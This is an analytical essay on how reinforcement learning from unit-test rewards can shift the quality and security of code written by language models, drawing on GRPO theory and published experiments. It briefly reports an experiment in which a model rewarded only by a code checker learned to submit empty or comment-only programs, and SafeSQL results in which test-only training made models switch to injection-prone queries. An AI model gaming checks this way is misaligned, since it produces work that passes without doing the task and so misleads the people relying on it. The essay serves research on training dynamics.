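# Forces that could preserve code quality when language models are rewarded only for passing tests

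## What does it mean to say that test-only rewards erode code quality?

Language models that write code are first pretrained to predict text from a very large body of writing and source code, most of it by people. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant approach to training code models after pretraining.

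Unit tests check what a program does, but not whether another programmer could read it or change it next year without breaking it. A test-only reward depends only on whether the tests pass, or how many do, so two programs that pass every test earn the same reward even if one is much harder to read and change. The drift thesis is the claim that training on such rewards makes a model's code less maintainable than it was before. Several forces might prevent this, and how much they have to prevent depends on exactly what the thesis asserts.

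### One training update

Researchers treat the model in training as a policy, which is a probability distribution over the programs it might write for a given problem. Training shifts those probabilities, often using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and that others soon applied to code.

Suppose the problem asks for a function that finds shortest distances in a network. The current model writes a group of programs for it, say 16, the number used per question in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Because sampling is partly random, the programs differ in their algorithms, variable names, comments and input checking. The trainer then runs the tests. The standard reward, defined in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), is 1 if a program gives the right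 output on every test and 0 otherwise. Some trainers reward partial success instead. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used the share of tests passed.

Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO gives each program an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make programs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule keeps each step small. In Robeyns and Aitchison's setup, a token (a word or fragment of code) in a passing program stops contributing to the update once it is 28% more likely than it was when the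 model sampled it.

When GRPO scores only the finished answer, it assigns the same advantage to every token in it, so a pointless check inside a passing program is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem. If all 16 programs pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the test results don't change the model. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that only a KL term can still contribute to the update in that case.

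That term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of ln(p/q) over programs drawn from the trained policy, where p is the probability that the policy gives a program and q is the probability that a reference model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference model writes a comment at the top of a function half the time and the trained policy does so nine times in ten, that habit accounts for 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The reference is often the starting model, which is the model before reinforcement learning begins. GRPO as DeepSeek published it multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximizes.

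### What counts as quality

The current edition of the international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO 2023), divides product quality into nine characteristics. It places functional correctness, the capability to provide accurate results, under functional suitability and treats maintainability as a separate characteristic. According to the standard's definition, reproduced by the software architecture site arc42, maintainability concerns how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. The ISO 25000 portal's page *Maintainability* lists five parts: modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. For the code of a single function, analysability and modifiability matter most. Analysability covers how easily someone can diagnose a failure or find the part that needs changing, and modifiability covers whether they can change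 it without introducing defects. Code quality here mainly means maintainability. Security and speed are separate, and a model can get better at one of these qualities while getting worse at another.

The definition is about the effort of future maintainers, which hardly anyone measures directly, so researchers use substitutes. The easiest to run is static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it. Robeyns and Aitchison combined tools that count overly complex functions, unused variables and imports, functions with too many arguments, poor names, missing documentation and missing type annotations, all in under a second per program. These counts are repeatable but only loosely linked to maintainability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics provided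 little information once the researchers controlled for size.

Human judges can assess qualities that automated counts miss, such as whether a change fits the project's conventions. For its FrontierCode benchmark, the company Cognition asked more than 20 open-source developers to define what they would accept into the projects they maintain. Their criteria, listed in *Introducing FrontierCode*, include style, adherence to the codebase's standards and whether a change stays within scope. Such judgments are slow and expensive, so many studies use another language model to score the code. A model judge can comment on naming or clarity across thousands of programs, but Kadam reports that its scores agree only weakly with people's. On one benchmark, model scores for readability correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Renaming variables or adding comments can also change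 a model judge's score. Whether a study finds a decline in quality may therefore depend on which of these measures it uses.

### The drift thesis and its example

A 2025 argument illustrates the thesis with two versions of breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest distances in a network by exploring it layer by layer. Here the search starts from several points at once.

The terse version has 14 lines and imitates the style of the original GPT-4 from 2023. It sets every distance to −1, puts the starting points in a queue, and works through the queue, giving each new neighbor a distance one greater than the current point's. A programmer can understand the idea quickly, but the code crashes every time because its last line refers to a variable that does not exist.

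The defensive version imitates Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, leading models of early 2025. It works, but it is more than three times as long. It handles an empty network, an empty list of starting points, duplicate starting points and points outside the network. It keeps a separate record of visited points, although the distances already hold that information. One branch updates a distance if the search later finds a shorter route, which cannot happen in breadth-first search. The function also drops invalid starting points without an error, so a mistake elsewhere in the software could go unnoticed.

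The causal claim behind the example is that GPT-4 produced code that looked like good human code because it learned from code people wrote and then from human ratings, whereas newer models train on tasks where the code has to run and pass. Under a test-only reward, an otherwise idiomatic program with a bug loses the whole reward, while a program with a redundant check loses little or nothing. In the group of 16 above, the terse program with the undefined variable would get −0.58 and the defensive program +1.73. A terse program without the bug would also get +1.73, because the reward depends on whether the code works and not on how cluttered it is.

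The example is limited evidence, though, because both programs are imitations, not recorded outputs. It also doesn't show that the clutter in the defensive version made the code correct. None of the extra checks would have prevented the terse version's bug, which a one-word correction fixes, and a model could in principle learn to write the terse version without the bug. Measurements of code quality would also be mixed. In a static analysis, the defensive version's branches would lower its score, but its type annotations and documentation, which the terse version lacks, would raise it.

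### Three claims under one name

People who say that test-only rewards are bad for code quality may mean that training raises pass rates but leaves maintainability unchanged. This is probably the least controversial reading, and Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment fits it. They trained small models with and without an added reward for quality, and blinded human judges preferred the quality-trained output of one model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, so the ordinary reward had left room for improvement. But this compares two trained models, so it cannot show that either became worse than it was before training.

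Another reading is that quality changes at random. Every passing program has accidental features, and the training update reinforces them along with the useful ones. Because the tests don't reward style, they don't correct random changes in it. Quality might then fall or rise, and the direction should vary across training runs that start from the same model.

The strongest reading is that training selects against quality because worse-written code passes more often. Suppose 8 of the 16 programs are terse and 8 are defensive, and 1 terse program and 3 defensive ones pass. The defensive programs then have an average advantage of +0.29 and the terse ones −0.29, so the update favors the defensive style even though style isn't part of the reward. The defensive style's higher probability of passing is its pass-rate advantage. If the pass-rate advantage persists across problems, repeated runs should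 move in the same direction, and the effect should grow with more training until something stops it.

Only random wandering and selection are drift. A failure to improve leaves nothing for a preserving force to do.

Anecdotes are rarely enough to distinguish these readings. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to multilingual pretraining, which suggests a tendency that training never corrected. But performance dropped slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which would suggest some selection against consistency. The case concerns reasoning text rather than code, but it shows that readability can be poor after training that never rewards it.

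### What there is to preserve

The pretrained prior is the set of habits and probabilities that a model acquired by predicting text and code. The model that reinforcement learning starts from may already differ from this prior. R1-Zero started directly from the pretrained model, but DeepSeek fine-tuned the later R1 on thousands of conversational examples before its first round of reinforcement learning. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, Kimi K2.5. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a further round of pretraining on data rich in code before reinforcement learning. A force that keeps the policy near its starting model therefore preserves that model's habits, which may differ from the pretrained prior.

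The prior is also not a standard of good code, because a model that predicts human code learns from both clear and careless programs. Kadam describes a study that gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, the situations in which human developers had introduced security flaws. Copilot reproduced the flawed code more often than the repaired code. In another study that Kadam cites, static analyzers found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs by ChatGPT. Preserving the prior can keep code quality from declining, but it cannot improve it.

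### Why commercial models settle little

It is hard to test the drift thesis on the code that today's products write, because their makers usually train them on more than tests. Cursor rewarded Composer 2.5 for the brevity and elegance of its output as well as for success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* describes additional feedback aimed at coding style. DeepSeek gave the released R1 further fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that included models of human preference.

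The evidence from finished models is also mixed. Kadam cites a finding that AI agents' code was 2.3 times more verbose than the code in 473 open-source Python repositories, which seems to support the thesis. But Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models found that maintainability rises with capability, which seems to refute it. Neither result shows how a model's code changed during training or separates the effect of the test reward from the effects of the rest of the training. A commercial model may write clean code because it was rewarded for clean code. The clutter in the defensive search function may equally come from fine-tuning examples or from human raters who liked thorough-looking answers. Experiments that train a model on tests alone and measure its code before and after are better evidence.

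### Forces that might hold quality in place

Trainers can add a KL penalty, so that a change in style lowers the total reward unless it makes more tests pass. Even without a penalty, on-policy training, in which the model learns only from its own current outputs, may tend toward solutions near the starting model; *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning forgets less. Training may also end before habits have changed much. Together AI reports that an agent rewarded for passing all tests went from 23% to 42% on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, in only 200 steps, although R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Clean structure may make a program more likely to pass, in which case a test-only reward would favor good code. A model that must debug its own code over a long task may also succeed more often when that code is legible,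 and some programmers predicted in 2025 that code would become much cleaner once training tasks were long enough to require such debugging.

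## How can a reward that ignores quality change it?

A test-only reward ignores style, but it makes passing programs more probable, along with the styles they are written in. The size of this effect depends on how often programs in each style pass and on what the model can learn from the passes and failures.

### Keeping only the programs that pass

If we sample many programs from the starting model and discard every program that fails the tests, the remaining programs follow the starting model's own distribution, restricted to programs that pass. If one passing program was twice as common as another before the filtering, it is still twice as common afterward. A passing program y with starting probability π₀(y) ends up with probability π₀(y)/P, where P is the starting model's pass rate, and a failing program ends up with probability zero.

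Shenfeld and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.1 of *RL's Razor* that, of all distributions that always pass, this filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof splits the divergence of any always-passing distribution into ln(1/P), which is the same for all of them, and its divergence from the filtered distribution, which is zero only for the filtered distribution itself. If the starting model passes 48% of the time, a policy that always passes must therefore have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.48), or about 0.73 nats, from it.

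Their Theorem 5.2 concerns policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. With a pass-or-fail reward, each update in effect filters the current policy and then moves the model as close to the filtered version as it can represent. Under the theorem's conditions, repeated updates lead to the always-passing policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution over programs, that policy is the filtered distribution from the lemma. Ideal training then produces the same code as sampling from the starting model until a program passes.

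Suppose the starting model writes clean code in 60% of its attempts at a problem and messy code in the other 40%. If both styles pass half the time, clean passing programs make up 30% of all attempts and messy ones 20%, so 60% of the passing programs are still clean. If clean code passes 40% of the time and messy code 60%, passing programs of each style make up 24% of all attempts, and the clean share of passing programs falls to 50%. If clean code passes 70% of the time and messy code 40%, those figures become 42% and 16%, and the clean share rises to 72%.

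The always-passing policy closest to the starting model can therefore differ from it in style. But the difference is limited, because the odds of clean code change only by the ratio of clean code's pass rate to messy code's. For clean code to fall from 60% to 10% of outputs, messy code would have to pass 13.5 times as often.

### The covariance rule

Training usually stops before every program passes, so the path matters as well as the endpoint. A common way to describe the path is to multiply each program's starting probability by e^(λr), where r is the program's reward and λ is the weight on reward, and then rescale the results to sum to one. At λ = 0 this is the starting model. As λ grows, failing programs become less likely relative to passing ones, and the distribution approaches the filtered distribution. The same formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β, where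 λ = 1/β.

Let q be a program's quality score. At weight λ, average quality is

E[q] = Σ π₀(y) q(y) e^(λr(y)) / Σ π₀(y) e^(λr(y)).

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of r in both sums, and the quotient rule gives

dE[q]/dλ = E[qr] − E[q] × E[r] = Cov(q, r).

As reward gets more weight, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and passing the tests. Training therefore raises quality if better code passes more often and lowers it if worse code does, even though the reward doesn't measure quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this kind of analysis to explain why models trained on human ratings agree more often with users' false beliefs. The result holds for any bounded trait, including code quality.

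With two styles, the covariance is c(1 − c)(a − b), where c is the share of clean code, a is its pass rate and b is the pass rate of messy code. In the example where messy code passes more often, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.048. Dividing by the overall pass rate of 0.48 gives the 10-point fall found above for complete filtering.

The factor c(1 − c) is small when c is near 0 or 1, so a nearly uniform habit changes little. If the starting model wrote clean code 99% of the time, the same pass rates would lower the clean share only to about 98.5%. A consistently clean starting model is therefore somewhat better protected than a mixed one.

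As the weight on reward increases, a pass-or-fail reward always moves code quality in the same direction. The direction can reverse when the reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose messy programs always pass 60% of the tests, while clean programs pass all of them half the time and none of them otherwise. Messy code has the higher average reward (60% against 50%), so a light weight on reward favors it. A heavy weight favors clean code, because only perfect scores matter then and only clean programs get them. Shapira and colleagues give a similar warning about rare outputs with very high rewards.

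The covariance also has to exist within a single problem, because GRPO compares programs only with others written for the same problem. Suppose a model writes clean code 90% of the time on easy problems and passes 90% of the time in either style. On equally many hard problems, it writes clean code 30% of the time and passes 30% of the time in either style. Overall, clean code passes 75% of the time and messy code only 37.5%. Yet reweighting would not change how often the model writes clean code, because both styles pass equally often on each problem. A finding that clean code passes more often can therefore predict the effect of training only if it comes from comparing solutions to the same problem.

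### Choosing programs and choosing a style

The filtering result assumes that the model can represent a policy that always passes, a condition Shenfeld and colleagues state in their appendix. They also note that neural networks do not generally have the geometry the proof requires, so real training may not reach the closest solution exactly.

The assumption is plausible for problems the model can learn to solve reliably. On a difficult new problem, however, the model may be unable to predict whether its program contains a bug. It may still have learned that programs with more input checks or shorter functions tend to pass.

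Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a model in this position. It first chooses a reasoning pattern and then produces an answer, and each pattern has a success rate that training cannot change. They show that, as the KL penalty goes to zero, the best policy always uses the most successful pattern, whichever pattern the starting model used most. They study mathematical reasoning, but a coding style can play the same role as a reasoning pattern.

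In the example where clean code passes 40% of the time and messy code 60%, one round of filtering lowers the clean share from 60% to 50%. If the model can learn only the new mix of styles, clean code still passes 40% of the time in the next batch. The clean share then falls to 40% after the second round, 31% after the third, and about 2.5% after the tenth. Each round is a complete cycle of filtering and refitting, and a single GRPO update usually moves the model much less.

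Even a tiny advantage in pass rate has this effect if it lasts. When clean code passes 49% of the time and messy code 50%, a model that can choose individual programs ends with 59.5% clean code, while one that can choose only a style falls to about 17% after 100 rounds.

| Clean code passes | Messy code passes | Final clean share if the model can choose programs | Final clean share if it can choose only a style |
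|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 49% | 50% | 59.5% | approaches 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | approaches 0% |
| 70% | 40% | 72% | approaches 100% |

The same equation describes both columns. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) studies an idealized form of training in which the logarithm of the ratio between two solutions' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their scores. For styles, the log-odds of clean code change at a rate equal to the pass-rate gap, so the total change is the gap added up over training. If the model learns which programs pass, both pass rates climb toward 100% and the gap closes. In the 40/60 example, the log-odds fall by about 0.41 and then stop. If the pass rates never change, the gap stays at 20 points and the log-odds keep falling.

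Real models probably lie between these extremes. A model may first shift toward messy code because it passes tests more often, and later learn to write clean code that passes equally often. The earlier shift would remain, because the reward would not favor switching back.

A style can also take a long time to become dominant. Chen and colleagues find that training converges quickly when the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one. This is always true with only two styles, because the average lies above the worse style's pass rate. With three or more, a common second-best style can delay a rare best one, and the delay grows extremely fast as the best style gets rarer.

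Their experiments partly support the assumption of fixed success rates. They compared models before and after training on number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics problems. The trained models shifted toward the more successful patterns, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes stayed nearly the same, most clearly on the number puzzles. But the more training also improves the weaker patterns, the less pressure there is to abandon them.

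Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) had more control over the starting habits in *Echo Chamber* because they pretrained small models from scratch. The pretraining data included mathematics solutions in several distinct formats, some written as code and some as prose. They then rewarded only correct answers to grade-school word problems. Before this reward was applied, one model with 150 million parameters wrote 62% of its answers in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of the TinyGSM dataset. Within one pass over the training problems, it wrote mostly in the TinyGSM format, so the effect was much closer to selecting one format outright than to modestly reweighting the mix.

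But models did not always converge on the more accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the model converged on that dataset's format, although its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. Initial pass rates were a good guide to the outcome in most of their runs.

### Why hard problems matter most

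Once a model solves an easy problem reliably, the styles no longer differ in pass rate, and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. If the model solves a problem only some of the time, its groups still contain both passes and failures, so GRPO can keep favoring a style that passes more often. Problems that the model never solves have no influence through the test reward, so the pressure on style comes mostly from problems near the limit of the model's ability.

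The same gap in pass rates also has a larger effect when few programs pass. If clean code passes 90% of the time and messy code 95%, filtering lowers the clean share from 60% to about 59%. If the rates are 10% and 15%, filtering lowers it from 60% to 50%. The gap is five percentage points in both cases, but the ratio of the messy pass rate to the clean one is much larger in the second.

Another reason is that a style can carry over from one problem to the next, whereas a particular correct program usually cannot. If training moves through a long series of difficult, unfamiliar problems, general habits are among the few things the model can reuse, such as checking for empty input or dividing a task into small functions. Training will favor defensive code if the first habit raises the pass rate more, and cleaner structure if the second does. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, because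 that depends on correlations that researchers have to measure.

### Chance in small groups

Quality can also change when clean and messy code are equally likely to pass. Suppose both pass half the time and a group of 16 programs contains 10 clean ones and 6 messy ones. The difference between their observed pass rates has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so a single group can easily show a larger gap by luck than the real 20-point gap in the earlier example. The update will then reinforce the style that happened to do better.

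*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so a group four times as large halves them. Averaging over many problems also reduces them. Over 100 independent groups like the one above, the standard deviation of the average gap is only about 2.6 points. The effect of a lasting pass-rate advantage grows in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise grows only with its square root. Chance therefore matters most for habits that barely affect passing or that come up on only a few kinds of problem.

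In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's idealized version of GRPO, correct solutions keep their relative probabilities, as in the filtering result. Sampling noise changes those probabilities at random, and nothing corrects the changes. In the standard model of neutral genetic drift, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. By that analogy, if 60% of a model's correct solutions start out clean, all of them would end up clean in about 60% of very long runs, and none would in the rest. The average over many runs would not change, but any single run could end up much better or worse.

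Rare solutions are especially vulnerable because a group may not contain them. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that a group has both passes and failures but misses a particular correct solution. Suppose half of all attempts pass and an unusually clear solution makes up 5% of attempts. The formula gives a 45% chance of this with groups of 2, 66% with groups of 8 and 19% with groups of 32. Very small groups often have no effect because all their programs get the same result, and large ones usually include the rare solution. With groups of intermediate size, an update can raise the total probability of passing while lowering the probability of correct programs that were not sampled.

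Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the more common of two correct solutions becomes more likely relative to the other, even on average. They disagree with Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar because the two papers model an update differently. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, each probability changes in proportion to its current size, which preserves the ratio between the two solutions. Lochab and colleagues give each solution its own adjustable score, and training raises that score more often when the solution is sampled more often. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the one that was most likely at the start took over. When all three started equally likely, an arbitrary one took over. Neither model fully describes a large network, where different programs depend on the same weights.

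If Lochab and colleagues are right about real models, training strengthens the starting model's most common coding style. This would improve quality if most of the model's passing programs are clean and reduce it if most are messy. A less common style may also become hard to recover. When only 1% of programs have that style, a group of 16 includes at least one only about 15% of the time.

*Echo Chamber* includes a possible example. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model only on TinyGSM, whose solutions are short Python programs, and then rewarded correct answers. The model increasingly copied the question into the description at the top of the function, left out other comments and settled on one kind of quotation mark. The kind of quotation mark doesn't affect whether a program gives the right answer, so the model is unlikely to have settled on one because it made programs more likely to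 pass. Unlike quotation marks, comments can affect how easy the code is to understand.

### Biases in the algorithm

The training algorithm can favor some outputs for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such a bias in how GRPO treats length. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so it divides the response's advantage by its length. With the advantages from the earlier group of 16, a passing response of 200 tokens gets about +0.0087 per token and one of 800 tokens gets about +0.0022, so among correct responses GRPO favors short ones. Failing responses of the same lengths get about −0.0029 and −0.0007 per token, so GRPO penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less.

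Liu and colleagues tested a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, responses grew less, and incorrect responses on the test problems were much shorter. Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm on which GRPO is based, and found the length bias in all of them.

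This result concerns the length of whole responses, which may include thousands of tokens of reasoning before a 14-line function, so a longer response can contain a shorter program. The bias may also be weak in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect under GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within a step. The paper finds a stronger effect under GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The length bias is therefore poor evidence that GRPO makes functions longer, although it could affect code length when the response is mostly code.

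Dividing by the standard deviation changes which problems have the most influence. Liu and colleagues describe this effect, as does *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training. If 8 of 16 programs pass, the division doubles the size of the update. If only 1 passes or only 1 fails, it multiplies the update by about 4. Compared with an algorithm that leaves this step out, GRPO therefore gives extra weight to whatever style works on problems the model rarely solves or rarely fails.

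Clipping may add a preference for habits that are already common. If it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28%, a token that starts at 10% reaches the limit at 12.8%, but one that starts at 90% never reaches it, because its probability cannot exceed 100%. *Spurious Rewards* uses this asymmetry to explain why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under such uninformative rewards, the share of answers that used code in their reasoning rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

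The explanation is disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another group's experiments, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse. That group attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Random rewards would still be a useful control in experiments on code quality, because they remove any real link between style and reward. If a coding habit changed as much under random rewards as under rewards for passing tests, the change could not be explained by the habit helping code pass.

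## What happened to quality when models were trained on tests alone?

Few experiments have measured the quality of a model's code both before and after training on a test-only reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative one in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their method, REAL, rewards a program for passing unit tests and for containing no flaws that an automatic checker can find. To learn what each half of the reward contributed, they trained some models on the tests alone and others on the checker alone.

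They trained the 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open family of code models, using PPO with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001). The test reward was the share of a task's unit tests that a program passed.

Each of the three datasets has its own checker. APPS+ contains short programming puzzles, and its checker is MyPy, a static analysis tool for Python that reports missing type annotations, values of the wrong type and similar problems. SafeSQL contains database lookup tasks, and its checker searches for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 kinds of security weakness. Since the last two datasets measure security, only APPS+ measures maintainability. In all three, a program counts as clean only if the checker finds nothing wrong.

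### What reweighting predicts

The simplest account of test-only training is that it shifts probability from failing programs to passing ones without changing the relative probabilities of programs within either group. Yao and colleagues don't test this account, but the rates they published are enough to test it.

Before training, the 7B model passed every test on 59.0% of the APPS+ tasks. It wrote clean programs for 15.8% of tasks, and programs that were both clean and correct for 10.8%. So 18.3% of its passing programs were clean, as were 12.2% of its failing ones. After training on tests alone, it passed every test on 66.7% of tasks. If the clean rates for passing and failing programs had stayed the same, the overall clean rate would have been 0.667 × 18.3% + 0.333 × 12.2%, or about 16%, but it was 15%.

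The same calculation gives a prediction for every model and dataset:

| Dataset and model size | Passed all tests, before → after | Clean before | Clean after, predicted | Clean after, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS+, 0.5B | 19.7% → 25.0% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 17.3% |
| APPS+, 3B | 49.9% → 56.1% | 14.1% | 14.8% | 14.6% |
| APPS+, 7B | 59.0% → 66.7% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 12.8% → 73.2% | 36.0% | 30.9% | 14.0% |
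| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28.0% → 76.8% | 33.5% | 37.3% | 28.0% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 29.9% → 78.0% | 39.0% | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41.2% → 77.6% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 4.7% |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45.9% | 45.4% | 8.2% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 5.9% |

The rule holds strictly only within a single task, but the calculation pools all the tasks in a dataset, so an error of a few percentage points means little. The prediction is close for the two larger models on APPS+. It fails on SafeSQL, where the predicted share for the 7B model was 90% and the observed share was 6%.

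### Type checking on short puzzles

The only direct evidence here on maintainability comes from the 519 test tasks in APPS+, and it shows little change. The number of clean programs fell by 23 for the smallest model, rose by 3 for the 3B model and fell by 4 for the 7B model. Changes of 3 or 4 programs could easily be due to chance. The fall of 23 is about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two sets of programs as independent samples, so it might be real.

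But that fall happened entirely among programs that failed their tests. Among the smallest model's passing programs, the clean share rose from 25% (26 of 102) to 30% (39 of 130). For the two larger models, it stayed at about 20% and 18%, respectively.

Yao and colleagues' full method suggests why test-only training changed quality so little. The 7B model they trained on both rewards passed 66.7% of APPS+ tasks, the same share as the test-only model, but 92% of its programs were clean, compared with 15%. Type annotations apparently neither helped nor hurt a program's chance of passing. When quality and passing are unrelated, their covariance is zero, so a test-only reward does not select for or against quality.

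This is weak evidence that maintainability in general is safe. More than three quarters of the programs already failed the MyPy check before training, so the score had little room to fall. The check is all or nothing, so a program with one missing annotation gets the same zero as a program with ten faults. Most of the models' output could therefore have become worse without affecting the score. MyPy also doesn't detect most of the clutter in the defensive search function described earlier, such as its redundant record of visited points. A model could write much more code in that style and keep the same score, or even improve it by adding annotations.

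A model can also satisfy the checker without writing good code. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the smallest model for clean code alone, its share of clean code on APPS+ rose to 99.8%, while its pass rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. In an early experiment on another dataset, a model rewarded this way learned to submit empty programs or only comments.

### Database queries

Suppose a program finds hotel rooms below a price the user types in. It can paste the typed text directly into the database query, or it can put a placeholder in the query and pass the price separately, which is called a parameterized query. Both versions return the right rooms when the user types an ordinary number. If an attacker types a database command instead, the first version may execute it, while the second treats it as a value.

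The 7B model wrote clean code on 75 of the 85 SafeSQL test tasks before training and on 5 after training on tests alone. The smaller models' counts fell from 46 to 4 and from 39 to 7. With 85 tasks, the standard error of each share is at most about 5 percentage points, so the small test set can't explain declines of 38 to 82 points.

Reweighting can't explain them either, even when the tasks aren't pooled. A program that passes every test gets the highest reward, so reweighting can't make it less likely. The share of programs that are both clean and correct should therefore stay the same or rise. It rose on APPS+ and SecCodePLT+ at every model size, but on SafeSQL it fell at every size, from 50 tasks to 3 for the 7B model. The argument strictly applies only to the tasks a model trains on, and these were new, but they closely resemble the training tasks because Yao and colleagues made the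 whole dataset by having GPT-4.1 write variations on a set of hand-built programs.

The result looks much more like a wholesale switch of style. In nearly every SafeSQL task, the model must decide how to put a user's input into a query. If it learns to paste the input in, it can do so on every task, and that one change of habit changes the entire score. Zhao and colleagues' models switched answer formats in mathematics in much the same way.

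What started the switch is less clear. If the models had simply favored whichever style passed more often at the start, the three sizes should have behaved differently:

| Model size | Clean programs that passed, before training | Flawed programs that passed, before training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17 of 46 (37%) | 18 of 39 (46%) |
| 3B | 23 of 39 (59%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
| 7B | 50 of 75 (67%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

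Flawed programs passed considerably more often than clean ones only in the smallest model, and in the 3B model the two passed at almost the same rate. In the 7B model clean programs passed more often, but ten flawed programs are too few for a reliable estimate. These figures also compare programs written for different tasks, while training compares programs written for the same task, so an advantage within tasks may not show up in these figures.

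Pasted queries also had little advantage by the end. The models that Yao and colleagues trained on both rewards passed the tests on 65, 72 and 73 of the 85 tasks, in order of size, which was one fewer at each size than the test-only models. At 3B and 7B, every query written by the models trained on both rewards was safe.

A temporary advantage could still have been enough to make pasting dominant. In a parameterized query, the values must match the placeholders in number and order, and a model that often gets this wrong will earn more reward by pasting values into the query text. Once pasting is dominant, the model practices its query logic in that style and rarely samples parameterized queries. It might later have been able to write them correctly, but switching back would not have earned it more reward.

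Chance is unlikely to explain why the flawed style took over in all three models. The style started at 46%, 54% and 12%, so under neutral drift this would happen only about 3% of the time. This estimate assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be, since the models share a family and a training set.

The checker may flag some pasted queries that an attacker couldn't exploit, because Yao and colleagues designed it to catch as many flaws as possible and it uses conservative rules to decide whether input is handled safely. But they used the same checker before and after training, so the models did change how they wrote queries.

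Injection is a security flaw rather than a maintainability problem, but the result still matters for the drift thesis. It is the only case in these data where training on tests alone almost completely removed a strong good habit. The habit's share started at 88%, and a KL penalty of this strength did not preserve it.

### A mixture of security weaknesses

SecCodePLT+ falls between the other two datasets. Its tasks involve many weaknesses, including unsafe file paths, weak cryptography and missing permission checks, so no single coding habit determines the score. The clean share fell by 22 percentage points in the smallest model, about 5 in the 3B model and about 4 in the 7B.

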